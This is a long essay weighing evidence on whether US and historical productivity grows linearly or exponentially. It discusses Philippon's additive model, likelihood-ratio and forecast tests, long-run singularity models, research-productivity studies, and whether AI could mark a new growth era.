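Part of the additive model's success may come from how it treats noise. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the simplest versions of the two models on American TFP since 1954. It finds that the data are about 50 times more probable under linear growth than under exponential growth. But the yearly swings in percentage growth have shrunk since the 1950s, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. An additive model with constant noise produces this pattern, because a disturbance of fixed size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. The exponential model assumes percentage swings of constant size, and this mistaken assumption lowers its likelihood.

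The author then let the size of the noise change over time in both models, and the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. A ratio of 1.56 raises the probability of linear growth to 61% for someone who began at 50%, and to 15% for someone who began at 10%, the weight Jones and colleagues used.

Philippon cites volatility as evidence for his model. Percentage growth was about three times as volatile before the Second World War as after it, while the standard deviation of the absolute changes was similar, at 0.13 before and 0.11 after. His model explains both the slowdown and the calmer growth with one assumption. That simplicity is a fair argument for it, but the Great Moderation may have had other causes, and volatility should not decide which model a forecaster uses to predict the trend.

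Tests that do not depend on the noise give a better answer. Philippon compares forecast errors, which requires no assumption about volatility, and the additive model's errors are smaller whether he measures them in levels or in logarithms. Jones and colleagues let the volatility of both models change up to three times between 1890 and 2022, and the weight on the additive model still ended near 1. They also used a ten-year horizon, whereas the LessWrong post scores each year's growth given the year before, and the two models differ least over a single year. If one of the models were fully correct, the longer horizon would add nothing, since the one-year forecasts already use all the data. If both are only approximations, though, the longer horizon puts more weight on errors that persist, which matter most for long-run growth.

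On the additive path, TFP growth falls from 2.1% in 1954 to 0.9% in 2019. Yearly growth varies by about 1.2 points, so a rough calculation gives a standard error of about half a point for a fall measured over 65 years. The fall would then be about 2.4 standard errors, which is consistent with the 2–4% in Philippon's simulations. This is stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.56 but much weaker than near-certainty. Not all of Philippon's data could be found for the post, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in the data.

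Over longer periods, the straight line does worse in the comparison. Philippon describes technology since the sixteenth century with lines that become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Report likelihood ratios* objects that this takes eleven parameters, while a single exponential curve has two. With the same number of breaks in both models, British data going back to the thirteenth century favoured exponential growth by a factor of 3,742. The author warns against taking that figure literally, because the software may have missed the best fit. The data are also poor, since TFP before 1890 is only GDP per head raised to the power of two thirds. But the basic objection is sound. A series of ever steeper lines can approximate an exponential curve, so a good fit supports the lines only if it is better than that of an equally flexible exponential model. Jones and colleagues show this for America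 since 1890, but nobody has shown it for the earlier centuries.

Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, similarly finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but considers the model incomplete, because it does not explain how often the line should become steeper or by how much.

Productivity could also follow a curve between a line and an exponential, and one reader of the LessWrong post asked why nobody had tried a polynomial of that kind. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject more weakly curved models. They claim only that the line is a useful approximation and that they can reject the strong curvature of the exponential model.

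Such curves are hard to rule out. On the additive path, American TFP rises from 1 to about 2.9 in 75 years. An exponential curve with the same start and end would be about 12% below that path at the halfway point. A curve with a φ of 0.3 would be only about 4% below it, which is less than the typical ten-year forecast error of 4.7%. The post-war tests are therefore much stronger evidence against a φ of 1 than for a φ of exactly 0, and a φ of 0.3 would describe the path of TFP almost as well. The difference becomes substantial over a century or more. If TFP starts at 1 and initially grows 2.5% a year, it reaches 4 after 120 years with a φ of 0 and after about 94 years with a φ of 0.3.

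### The narrower claim and the years since 2022

The claim has become more modest over time. Philippon wrote in 2022 that TFP growth was linear across countries and time periods, and the February 2026 draft still reported strong evidence for this across countries. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe other countries' TFP as consistent with the additive model and inconsistent with the exponential one. The narrower claim fits the results better, given how far TFP increments fell in Japan and the euro area.

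They also now call American growth "conditionally additive", meaning that in their models, once the current trend is known, the level of TFP does not help predict the next increment. The trend itself can still drift or jump, so the claim is compatible with a future acceleration and does not imply that the increment of the past 75 years will continue.

Their data end in 2022, a weak year. In the official series for private business outside farming, FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), TFP fell by 1.1% in 2022, then rose by 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in 2023–25, an average of 1.3%. The additive path implies a little under 0.9%, and steady growth at the post-war average implies about 1.4%. Three years of data are far too few to choose between them, because the standard error of a three-year average is about 0.7 percentage points.

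Even the longer official record since 1990 shows no clear downward trend in productivity growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), growth averaged 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25. The additive model predicts that growth would fall by only about a third of a percentage point over those 35 years, which is less than it changed from one period to the next. Most of the evidence for a falling growth rate comes from comparing the years since 1990 with the decades before.

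Economists at the San Francisco Federal Reserve describe the same history without linking growth to the level of productivity. In their model, growth switches between long periods of high and low average rates, with a high period in the late 1990s and a low one in the 2010s. Their *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability that the economy was in a high period at the end of 2025 at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of model, in which growth can return to an earlier high rate. In the additive model, a return to the 2.5% growth of 1947 would require increments almost three times as large as the post-war average.

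## Jumps in growth between historical eras

Increments have jumped by more than that before. Philippon traces TFP in the most advanced economy back to 1550, using Britain until 1930 and the United States afterwards, with the 1930 level set to 1. The series is flat at about 0.3 until 1650 and then follows three straight lines, each steeper than the last.

| Era | Yearly increment | Level at start and end | Growth at start | Growth at end |
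|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.49 to 0.95 | 0.94% | 0.48% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 1.00 to 4.76 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

(The second line ends at 0.95 instead of 1 because it is a fit to noisy data.)

Growth falls throughout each era. At each break between eras, the increment and the growth rate both jump, and then growth starts falling again, so a graph of the growth rate has a sawtooth shape. The low points also rise over time. In 2020, after ninety years of decline, growth was still about as fast as in 1830, at the start of an earlier era.

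The relation between growth and productivity depends on which years one compares. Growth falls as productivity rises within an era, but both rose from one era to the next, with average growth going from 0.27% to 0.66% and then to 1.7%. In the equation dA/dt = c · A^φ, this corresponds to φ staying at zero while c grew 4.4-fold in 1830 and ninefold in 1930. Even with an exact value of φ, one can forecast growth only until c next jumps.

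### How fragile the early figures are

The inverse relation is well supported only in the last of the three eras. An exponential curve from the 1650 level to the 1830 level is never more than 3% below the straight line, and between 1830 and 1930 the largest gap is about 5%. Reconstructions of early British output are not accurate enough to detect differences this small. After 1930 the gap reaches 25%, which is why the post-war forecast tests could distinguish the exponential and linear models.

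Nobody has measured British TFP directly for most of this period. Philippon instead uses GDP per head from the Maddison Project, raised to the power of two thirds. That works only if hours per head and capital's share of income are constant, and he calls these assumptions "heroic". Hours probably rose, as cottage industries spread after 1650 and people worked more after 1770. If hours per head rose by, say, a quarter between 1650 and 1830, more than a third of the apparent TFP gain in that era came from extra work.

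GDP per head also misses progress that went into feeding more people. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Charles Jones (1999) models an economy where technology and population rise for thousands of years while living standards barely change, and then consumption per head rises sharply in less than two centuries. Philippon's method would show almost no TFP growth in such an economy before that sharp rise. The flat line before 1650 is therefore poor evidence that technology stood still, and the first break may partly mark when better technology began to raise incomes.

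The 1930 break is much better documented, but the switch from British to American data exaggerates it. In the American series that Jones and colleagues use, increments rose by a factor of only about 3.5. American growth just before the break was roughly 1.1%, more than twice the figure in the series that splices British and American data.

A formal test on the American increments finds a single break, in 1933, and firmly rejects the hypothesis of no break. For the breaks in 1650 and 1830, Philippon relies on the shape of the series and on historians' accounts. The economy was at the bottom of the Depression in 1933, so some of the growth that followed was recovery, but recovery can't explain why TFP has stayed near the steeper line ever since. The economic historian Alexander Field considers 1929–41 the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. Firms were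 then using electric power and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention.

### A straight line with occasional jumps

To combine the lines and the breaks, Philippon proposes a mixed model:

A(t+1) = A(t) + b(t+1) + noise

b(t+1) = b(t), with probability 1 − p

b(t+1) = ξ · A(t), with probability p

In the model, productivity rises in most years by the same amount as the year before. Each year there is also a small probability p that a new general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as electricity) resets the annual increase to a fraction ξ of current productivity, so ξ is the growth rate at the start of the new era. Growth is purely additive if p is 0 and exponential if p is 1. The historical values of ξ are 0.35%, 0.94% and 4.4%, and p is estimated at no more than 1% a year.

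Over a year or a decade, this is almost the same as additive growth. Take p as 0.8%, for three breaks in 370 years, and ξ as 1.9%, the average of the three. The expected increment after 2020 is then

0.992 · 0.0418 + 0.008 · 0.019 · 4.7 ≈ 0.0422

If the level were twice as high and the current increment the same, the expected increment would rise by less than 2%, whereas in the exponential model it would double.

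Over many centuries, the jumps matter more than the slowdowns between them. Suppose that a break comes every 120 years and always restarts growth at 2%. In each era, TFP rises by a factor of 1 + 0.02 · 120 = 3.4, while growth falls from 2% to 0.6%. These gains compound, so after three eras TFP has risen 39-fold, compared with 8-fold if it had kept rising by the first era's annual increment. Growth averages about 1% a year however high TFP gets, so TFP grows exponentially in the long run even though φ is zero in almost every year.

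Three breaks are too few to estimate precisely how often to expect another. If breaks arrive at random, three in 370 years is compatible with anything from one every 40 years to one every 600. Three breaks also can't establish that jumps are proportional to the level, the assumption that makes long-run growth exponential. ξ also rose each time. If that was a trend, growth across eras has been faster than exponential, but three random draws would come out in ascending order one time in six.

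It is also unclear whether a new technology raises the increment permanently. Philippon speculates that TFP growth was weak in the late 1970s because electricity's effect was fading, and that it later picked up because of information technology. If these effects do fade, TFP needs a steady supply of new technologies to keep growing by a constant increment, and the near-constant increment since 1930 is partly luck.

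### If the 1930 break had come in 1910

Philippon argues that exponential growth is implausible by imagining that the American shift of 1930 had happened in 1910. He puts growth at 1% before the shift and 3.3% after it, so growth would have been 2.3 points higher for twenty years. Under exponential growth, this would raise TFP by 58%, and the gap would persist to 2020. Labour productivity, which rises with TFP to the power of 1.5, would be twice as high. Under additive growth, TFP would gain about 0.8 on a 2020 level of 8, or 10%, and GDP would be about 15% higher. Philippon finds it "wildly implausible" that adopting electricity twenty years earlier would have doubled today's GDP.

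The two models give similar immediate effects but diverge later. American TFP was around 1.8 in 1930 on this scale, so a gain of 0.8 would have made it 44% higher that year, not far from 58%. In the additive model the gain then stays at 0.8 as TFP grows, while in the exponential model it grows in proportion to TFP.

The figure of 58% rests on the assumption that the economy gets twenty additional years of 3.3% growth, with growth after 1930 unchanged. But American growth did not stay at 3.3%. Suppose instead that the burst lasted twenty years and growth was about 1.2% afterwards, which roughly matches the actual rise to 2020. Starting the burst twenty years earlier then replaces twenty years of 1% growth with twenty years of 1.2% growth, so TFP in 2020 is only 4% higher, less than the additive model implies. Philippon could fairly answer that growth is no longer steadily exponential if its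 rate falls at a set time. So the argument works against a constant growth rate, but not against percentage growth that varies over time.

It also does little to show that φ is exactly zero. If the gain is 44% in 1930, it is still 44% in 2020 when φ is 1, but it shrinks to 20% when φ is 0.5 and to 10% when φ is 0. A 20% gain in 2020 isn't absurd, so this doesn't rule out a φ of 0.5.

Philippon's mixed model brings back some of the persistence he objects to, because the percentage gain from an early start shrinks only until the next break. Had the 1830 break come in 1810, TFP would have been 7.5% higher by 1930. The next increment is proportional to the level, so it would also have been 7.5% larger, and TFP would still be 7.5% higher today. With jumps of a fixed absolute size, the gain would have shrunk to 1.5%.

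### Growth that rose with the size of the economy

Other researchers see in the long-run record a continuous acceleration instead of separate eras. They usually fit the equation

growth rate = s · Y^B

where Y is the world's population or output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0. If B is positive, growth rises with the level, and Y becomes infinite at a finite date. In the notation used for technology, B is φ − 1, so additive growth is a B of −1.

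| | Measure and period | B | Effect of doubling the level on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | World population, most of history | 1 | doubles |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 0.55 | rises by 46% |
| Garfinkel | World population, up to 1700 | −0.2 to 0.5 | between a fall of 13% and a rise of 41% |

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) argues that more people produce more ideas and that better technology feeds more people, so the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. The paper reports that the data support this prediction, and that among societies cut off from each other, those that began with more people had faster technological change.

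The figures Charles Jones lists fit the idea loosely. Population grew by less than 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BC, and by 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC, when it rose from 50 million to 170 million. But in the next thousand years growth fell to 0.04% a year, although there were more people.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fits world output with a model that includes random shocks, so a plague or a war can set the economy back for centuries. The median simulation starting from 2019 reaches infinite output in 2047. Davidson describes how growth accelerated in the same data, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

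Roodman also checked how well the model predicts each observation from the earlier ones. Output was above the 90th percentile of the simulations in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low relative to the simulations at all four dates since 1990. Although he set out to fit a single curve, he concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is evidence for distinct eras.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the earlier data can support any such curve. He traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000–400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fits the equation to population up to 1700, the estimate of B is not significantly different from zero. He prefers to see the Industrial Revolution as a single transition, in which some barrier to growth fell. If population drives invention, it is hard to explain why Britain,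 with a tiny share of the world's people, made most of the key innovations while China, with about thirty times as many people as Britain, made little technological progress.

Garfinkel's regression does not rule out acceleration. Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel's range extends to 0.5, close to Roodman's own estimate. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed comparing longer periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. But the case for early acceleration depends heavily on the uncertain population estimate for AD 1. If that estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the implied factor is about 100, which is quite possible.

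The positive relation fails after the middle of the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman, and then fell by half while the population more than doubled. The population therefore grew by a roughly constant number of people each year, averaging a little over 80 million. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extended the earlier trend, tongue in cheek, to an infinite population on 13 November 2026. World output has also fallen behind Roodman's fitted curve, which implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

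These long-run estimates may seem to contradict a φ of zero, but they measure something else. φ describes the effect of technology with research effort held fixed, while B includes the growth in the number of people who have ideas. Suppose that φ is zero and each person produces ideas at a steady rate, so dA/dt = k · P, where P is population. Suppose also that land earns a third of output and that population always grows until income per head is back at subsistence. P is then proportional to A³, which gives

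growth rate of A = k · P / A, proportional to P^(2/3)

Each doubling of the population therefore raises growth by 59%, even though existing technology doesn't help inventors. Population stopped responding to output once families became smaller. If it then levels off, the same equation implies that technology grows by constant increments. Thousands of years of acceleration are thus compatible with percentage growth in technology tending to slow as technology advances, as long as the number of inventors grew fast enough to outweigh that effect.

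Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, explains the eras differently. Each invention or reform raises output quickly at first, then by less and less until everyone has adopted it. Growth looks exponential when many of these advances come close together, and looks like stagnation when they are far apart. An invention has little effect on total output if it improves only a small sector, such as manufacturing in the mostly agricultural economy of 1300. On this account, the timing of the next acceleration depends on what people invent and where they can use it, and is hard to predict from the level of productivity.

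### Whether AI would be another break

In the mixed model, a break is a lasting rise in the yearly increment, so a year or two of fast growth that leaves later increments unchanged does not count. With p at 0.8%, the chance of a break within thirty years is about one in five, before considering anything known about AI. This is a reason not to treat the post-war line as permanent, but there have been so few breaks that the chance could as easily be 5% or 50%.

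A new era in the model would not always raise growth. TFP growth on the additive path is now about 0.9%, so a new ξ of 0.94%, as in 1830, would barely change it, and one of 0.35%, as in 1650, would slow it. This is odd, because firms would be unlikely to give up existing technologies for worse ones. It makes more sense to ask how much AI would add to the present increment. If AI multiplied the increment by about three and a half, as happened in the United States in the 1930s, TFP growth would rise to roughly 3.1%. Labour productivity growth would reach about 4.7% once firms had added the equipment to match.

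How soon we could detect a break in the data depends mostly on its size. TFP growth varies by about 1.2 percentage points from year to year. The table shows how long the expected rise in average growth would take to reach two standard errors, assuming that growth before the break was exactly 0.9% and that we know the date of the break.

| Increment compared with today's | TFP growth at first | Years of data |
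|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.35% | 28 |
| 2 times | 1.8% | 7 |
| 3.5 times | 3.1% | 1 to 2 |

Even after that many years, a test would miss the break about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as long.

In practice both assumptions are too optimistic. Estimates of the current trend differ by half a percentage point, and nobody knows in advance when a break will begin. After a sudden jump, the slow-moving trend estimate of Jones and colleagues would take ten years to move halfway to the new growth rate and more than thirty to move nine tenths of the way. A method designed to look for jumps would react faster but raise more false alarms. Even a boom that lasts almost a decade can fade, as the American one of 1995–2004 did.

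The 1930s show that a jump in growth can take a long time to recognize. Robert Solow wrote in 1957 that there seemed to be a break around 1930, but he claimed only "some evidence" that progress had been slower before it, even though his data covered nearly twenty years after it. The break more than tripled the increment, though the Depression and the war made the years that followed unusually hard to interpret.

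A single break, however large, would not bring lasting explosive growth. For output to grow by 30% a year with constant hours of work, TFP would have to grow by about 20%, which requires an annual increment around 22 times today's. If the increment then stayed constant, TFP would double in five years and output growth would fall to 15%. To keep growth above 30%, the increments would have to keep rising. AI could raise them if extra output paid for more AI researchers, much as it once fed more people.

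## Why advances may become harder or pay less

Whether AI researchers could keep raising the increments depends on how much each additional researcher adds. So far a single constant, c, has stood for research effort and every other influence apart from the level of technology. Separating research effort from the rest gives

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

growth rate = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, and θ covers whatever else affects its results, such as the talent of researchers and the quality of their institutions. Doubling the effort yields twice as much new technology if the exponent λ is 1, but only 41% more if λ is one half. λ could be below 1 because, for instance, rival teams duplicate each other's work.

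As before, φ measures the net effect of existing technology, such as computers and microscopes, helping researchers and of easy discoveries being used up. The growth rate of A stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A.

Paul Romer's 1990 model, later the basis of his Nobel Prize, sets both λ and φ to 1. Growth is then θ·S, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen enormously while growth had stayed roughly flat, so φ must be well below 1 or extra effort must add very little. Romer has since accepted this. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), he said the cause could be either the difficulty of expanding research quickly or the depletion of easy discoveries.

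The economist Benjamin Jones described in 2009 how accumulated knowledge can slow researchers down, because newcomers to a mature field have more to learn before they reach its frontier. He found that as knowledge grows, inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams, as one would expect if each person masters a smaller part of the field. Longer training alone has a modest effect. If it ends at 30 instead of 25 and careers end at 60, researchers lose a seventh of their productive years. Narrower specialisation also slows research, though that effect is harder to estimate. Fort and colleagues point out that he did not link either trend to total output in the data. The need for training may hold AI back less, since engineers can copy a trained system instead of training each new one from the start.

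### Research effort behind chips, crops and the economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of growth. They divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers, and then calculated

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

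If λ is 1, this equals θ·A^(−β), so it falls as technology advances whenever β is positive.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law. The effective number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop yields rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet TFP growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Their β for the whole economy is about 3.1, which means that a 3.3-fold rise in TFP cuts research productivity 41-fold.

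The 18-fold figure for chips is the best known, but the feedback is far weaker for chips than in the rest of the evidence. The number of transistors doubled twenty times over the period, so each doubling required only about 15% more research than the one before, which implies a β of about 0.2. The crop figures imply a β between 3 and 5. At a β of 3.1, research effort has to rise more than eightfold for each doubling of TFP. These values are not directly comparable, however, because nobody knows how much a doubling of transistors adds to output. If it makes a computer only slightly more useful, the β for chips could be small when measured in transistors but large when measured in economic value.

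Bloom and colleagues studied single products to answer a defence of Romer's model. Charles Jones (2023) explains in *How I Work and Other Random Points* that several economists had suggested the number of products grows with the number of researchers. Research per product would then stay constant, and so would growth, even as total research rose. The case studies count against this because research effort rose steeply within each product. But the case studies can't show that research is getting harder across the whole economy, since new fields may replace exhausted ones. Only the aggregate figures, which depend on TFP, address that question.

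Guzey and colleagues argue that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although GDP per head had doubled. Italy had not lost technology over that period, so TFP must also reflect recessions and how well an economy allocates its workers and capital.

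This is a good reason to distrust TFP over a single decade or in a single country, but a much weaker objection to the long-run result. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, technology would now be advancing by more than 20% a year. Even if technology is advancing three times as fast as TFP indicates, research productivity has fallen about 14-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if it adds a fixed number of transistors. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The research equation makes the choice unnecessary because both figures describe the same relationship. The number of transistors rose about 1.16 million-fold,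 which implies a rise of more than 60,000-fold in transistors added per researcher when φ is 0.79, and an 18-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher with the corresponding β of 0.21.

In medicine, estimates of research productivity depend on how ideas are assumed to affect life expectancy. Bloom and colleagues measured progress against cancer and heart disease in years of life saved, and found that research productivity fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25. Guzey and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, which gives a 1.2-fold increase in research productivity instead. Under that assumption, ideas have not become harder to find, but each additional year of life takes about 2.7 times as many ideas as the one before.

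The 18-fold figure is uncertain. It drops to eightfold when Bloom and colleagues leave out research on things other than semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues show that it could even become a halving if much of the remaining research had aims other than denser chips, the best engineers had moved to software, and large old firms had become slower. They don't believe research effort really stayed constant, and only want to show how much the estimate leaves out. Lost talent and bureaucracy would also affect θ, not φ, so they could make research less productive even if technology itself had no effect on the difficulty of the next advance.

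### Additive growth when research effort rises

In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues argue that linear productivity growth strengthens their case that ideas are getting harder to find. If research must grow exponentially just to keep productivity rising linearly, exponential productivity growth would be even harder to achieve. This seems to conflict with Philippon, who takes linear growth as evidence that φ is 0.

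The conflict disappears once research effort is in the equation. If θ is constant, the increment θ·S^λ·A^φ stays the same only if the growth of S and the growth of A cancel:

λ · (growth rate of S) + φ · (growth rate of A) = 0

φ = −λ · (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of A)

If research effort were constant, this would give Philippon's φ of 0. But research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, or about 4% a year, while American TFP has grown by about 1.4% a year since the war. With a λ of 1, φ is −4/1.4, or about −2.9, and β is about 3.9. Each doubling of technology then cuts the growth rate from a given research effort to about one fifteenth of its previous level.

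If TFP had instead grown by a constant percentage, the same figures would give a β of 2.9 and a φ of −1.9, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Switching between linear and exponential TFP growth therefore changes φ by only 1, while allowing for the growth of research effort changes it by about 3.

The table repeats the calculation for several measures of research effort. The researcher counts come from Charles Jones, and TFP follows the additive path, starting at 1 in 1947 and rising by 0.025 a year.

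| Research effort | Growth of S per year | Growth of A per year | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| US population, 1947–2019 | 1.1% | 1.43% | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| US researchers, 1981–2003 | 3.4% | 1.18% | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| US researchers, 2003–18 | 2.1% | 0.97% | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OECD researchers, 1981–2003 | 4.1% | 1.18% | −3.5 | −1.7 |
| OECD researchers, 2003–18 | 2.8% | 0.97% | −2.9 | −1.4 |
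| World researchers, 1991–2003 | 3.2% | 1.11% | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| World researchers, 2003–18 | 3.0% | 0.97% | −3.1 | −1.5 |

Foreign researchers matter because American firms use their discoveries too. Every count of researchers puts φ near −3 if λ is 1, and near −1.5 if λ is one half. Philippon has doubts about research data, and if innovative effort outside formal research grew more slowly than research did, total effort grew by less than 4% and φ is closer to zero. But a φ of zero is hard to justify, because even if ideas occur to people at a steady rate per person, the number of people has more than doubled.

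The calculation also assumes that θ did not change. If θ fell by 2% a year, because talent went elsewhere or institutions decayed, φ would be about −1.4 instead of −2.9. Over a single stretch of history, a steady decline in θ looks almost the same as a steady rise in the difficulty of new discoveries, because technology advances as time passes. Fort and colleagues note that economists can always make the equation fit by choosing a suitable β for each period or industry. The estimate of φ therefore depends on a causal assumption that economists cannot test with aggregate data.

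A fixed φ also gives an exactly straight line only if growth in research slows along with TFP growth. If φ is −3 and λ is 1, research must always grow three times as fast as TFP, so as TFP growth fell from 2.5% to 0.9% a year, research growth would have to fall from 7.5% to under 3%. The number of American researchers has grown more slowly since 2003. If research effort instead kept growing at 4% a year, TFP growth would level off at 1% a year (4% divided by a β of 4), and the line would begin to curve upward.

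Charles Jones, drawing on earlier work by Samuel Kortum, describes a process in which research grows at a steady percentage rate but productivity rises in a straight line. Each attempt to find a better technique is a random draw, and productivity is the best draw so far. Suppose an idea one unit better is always ten times as rare. Ten draws will then typically reach a level of about 1, a hundred draws 2, and a thousand draws 3. If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year, it rises tenfold about every 58 years, and productivity gains one unit each time.

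Ideas may not follow this distribution. If very good ideas are less rare than it implies, the same growth in draws can make productivity grow exponentially. If ideas follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the increases in productivity shrink. Jones also shows that productivity can grow exponentially even when good ideas are rare, if researchers combine existing ingredients and the number of combinations they try grows explosively. So the model shows how productivity could grow in a straight line, but it gives no strong reason to expect that.

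A φ of 0 and a φ of −3 lead to very different forecasts if the growth of research effort changes. Suppose technology now grows 1% a year and research effort stops growing. Technology then takes 100 years to double if φ is 0, and 375 years if φ is −3. If research effort instead doubles once and stays there, with a λ of 1, technology growth jumps to 2% a year in either case. It takes 50 years to fall back to 1% if φ is 0, and less than 13 years if φ is −3.

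Growth can't rely forever on a rising share of people doing research, because that share can't exceed 100%. Charles Jones attributes about 0.7 percentage points of the 1.3% yearly growth in American TFP since the 1950s to this rising share, another 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, and only 0.3 to population growth. In his model, only population growth can last, so long-run growth would be about 0.3% a year unless something such as AI takes the place of the additional researchers. The split depends on his assumption that a 1% increase in research eventually raises output per person by a third of a percent, which is in line with a β of 3.

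### Philippon's model of new products

Philippon explains additive growth by the supply of possible ideas. In his model, output per hour is proportional to N, the number of different products that people have invented. At any time there is a pool of M potential new products, each with its own development cost. A firm develops a product if the cost is below the value of the patent, which equals the yearly profit divided by the interest rate. If F is the share of the pool that passes this test, then

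dN/dt = F · M

Suppose there are 10,000 products, the pool holds 1,000 ideas a year, and a fifth of those ideas are worth developing. The number of products then grows by 200, or 2%. If the pool stays at 1,000, growth is additive: there are still 200 new products a year when the total reaches 20,000, so the growth rate has fallen to 1%. If the pool is always a tenth of the number of products, it holds 2,000 ideas when there are 20,000 products, and growth is still 2%.

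Textbook models usually rest on an unstated assumption that firms can develop unlimited new products at a fixed cost, and so never run out of products to develop. Philippon remarks that, taken literally, this would mean someone could have invented the iPhone in 1900 and only the expense prevented it.

His doubts about a proportional supply of ideas don't support a constant one. If ideas come from people, M grows with the population, and a larger population also makes each product more profitable. Increments should therefore have grown, unless something else was making new products harder to develop.

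The model also fits research spending poorly. It predicts that total spending on innovation will be constant in the very long run, and so will fall as a share of GDP. Philippon replies that firms' market values have risen relative to GDP, which suggests that successful innovations have become more valuable and would justify more spending. But more valuable patents should also lead firms to develop a larger share of the pool of ideas, which would make the productivity increments larger. He suggests that ideas may have become more expensive to develop at the same time, which would keep the increments constant. With that addition, his account is close to that of Bloom and colleagues.

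The exponent φ also matters for research policy. Philippon argues that the case for subsidies is weaker under additive growth, because the gain from an extra discovery does not grow with technology. If φ were −3, the gain would shrink to an eighth of its original size by the time technology had doubled, because researchers would have made most of the same progress anyway. Subsidies may still be worthwhile, since other firms benefit from a discovery without paying for it.

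### Patents and the growth that follows them

All these estimates relate research directly to growth. If growth per researcher falls, they don't show whether ideas have become harder to find or each idea adds less to output. Asterisk, a magazine, gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate even though the researchers had succeeded.

Fort and colleagues separate the two steps by using patents as a count of ideas:

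growth per research dollar = patents per research dollar × growth per patent

Researchers matched patents to almost all private nonfarm American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. By 2012–16, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar as in 1977–81. Citations by other firms and breakthrough patents also rose relative to research spending, although breakthrough patents surged in the middle of the period and then fell back. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

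Earlier studies found a decline in patents per dollar, partly because they relied on listed companies. Fort and colleagues find the same decline in patent grants at listed firms, but those firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% to 30% as firms in software, professional services and wholesale trade took out more patents.

They also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research tended to get 0.26% more patents. By the 2010s, the increase was 0.48%. If these relationships held for very large changes, a firm that multiplied its research spending by ten would have gotten 1.8 times as many patents in the late 1970s and three times as many in the 2010s. These estimates are related to λ but differ from it because they leave out duplication between firms and the benefit firms get from each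 other's discoveries.

Fort and colleagues also estimated average patenting in each five-year period, after allowing for each firm's research, and found a significant decline in only two of 18 versions. However, one of those two uses patent grants and research spending, the version closest to the research equation. Because the effect of research on patents also varies by period in these estimates, measuring research in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the trend in the averages, so the test is weak evidence either way.

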